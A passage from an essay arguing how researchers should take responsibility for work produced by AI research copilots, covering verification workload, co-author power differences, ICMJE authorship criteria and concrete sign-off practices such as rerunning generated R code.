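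The objection is that if nobody has the time or skill to check a copilot's work, making researchers responsible for it only makes their sign-off a formality. *Guangming Daily* asks whether it is reasonable to hold researchers fully responsible for output from a system whose internal logic they can't fully understand. Instruments and statistical packages are a poor comparison because people have tested them for a defined purpose, while a copilot may do something different each time. A researcher reading 200 lines an hour would need more than five working weeks to read the 42,000 lines of code from an average Kosmos run. In a 2025 survey cited by *Issues in Science and Technology*, 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work, but only 27% felt adequately trained in them.

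Power differences between co-authors also matter. A doctoral student may sign off a draft in a hurry because her supervisor has set a deadline to submit it. If the methods are wrong, she could face the same investigation as her supervisor.

The objection is right that being responsible for a paper doesn't make authors able to check it, but that is no reason for anyone else to answer for it. Authors can always leave out what they can't check. Under the ICMJE's criteria, they agree to make sure that questions about any part of the paper are investigated and resolved, and they should know which co-author is responsible for what. They aren't each expected to be able to redo every part. A clinician can vouch for a paper whose statistics she doesn't understand because a statistician on the author list can explain them. If a copilot did the statistics, nobody has that role until the laboratory names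 a person who can explain them.

The laboratory should choose the people who will check the paper's statements before drafting starts, and give them time to do it. If a paper contains 80 statements that need checking and each takes four minutes, the work takes five hours and 20 minutes. A group that can't spare that time should shorten the paper or submit later. The supervisor should sign for both the schedule and the scientific content, and a student must be able to refuse to sign without being punished.

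A useful sign-off describes the check. A later investigator can test "I compared the methods with notebook pages 40 to 58 and removed two steps", but not "I reviewed the manuscript". Zhu Chen, an economist at China Agricultural University, builds a similar check into her research system. It produces complete R code with every study, and a researcher reruns it on the original data to confirm that the regression results match the report. The rerun can't show whether the regression was the right method, so someone who knows the method has to sign off on that choice separately.
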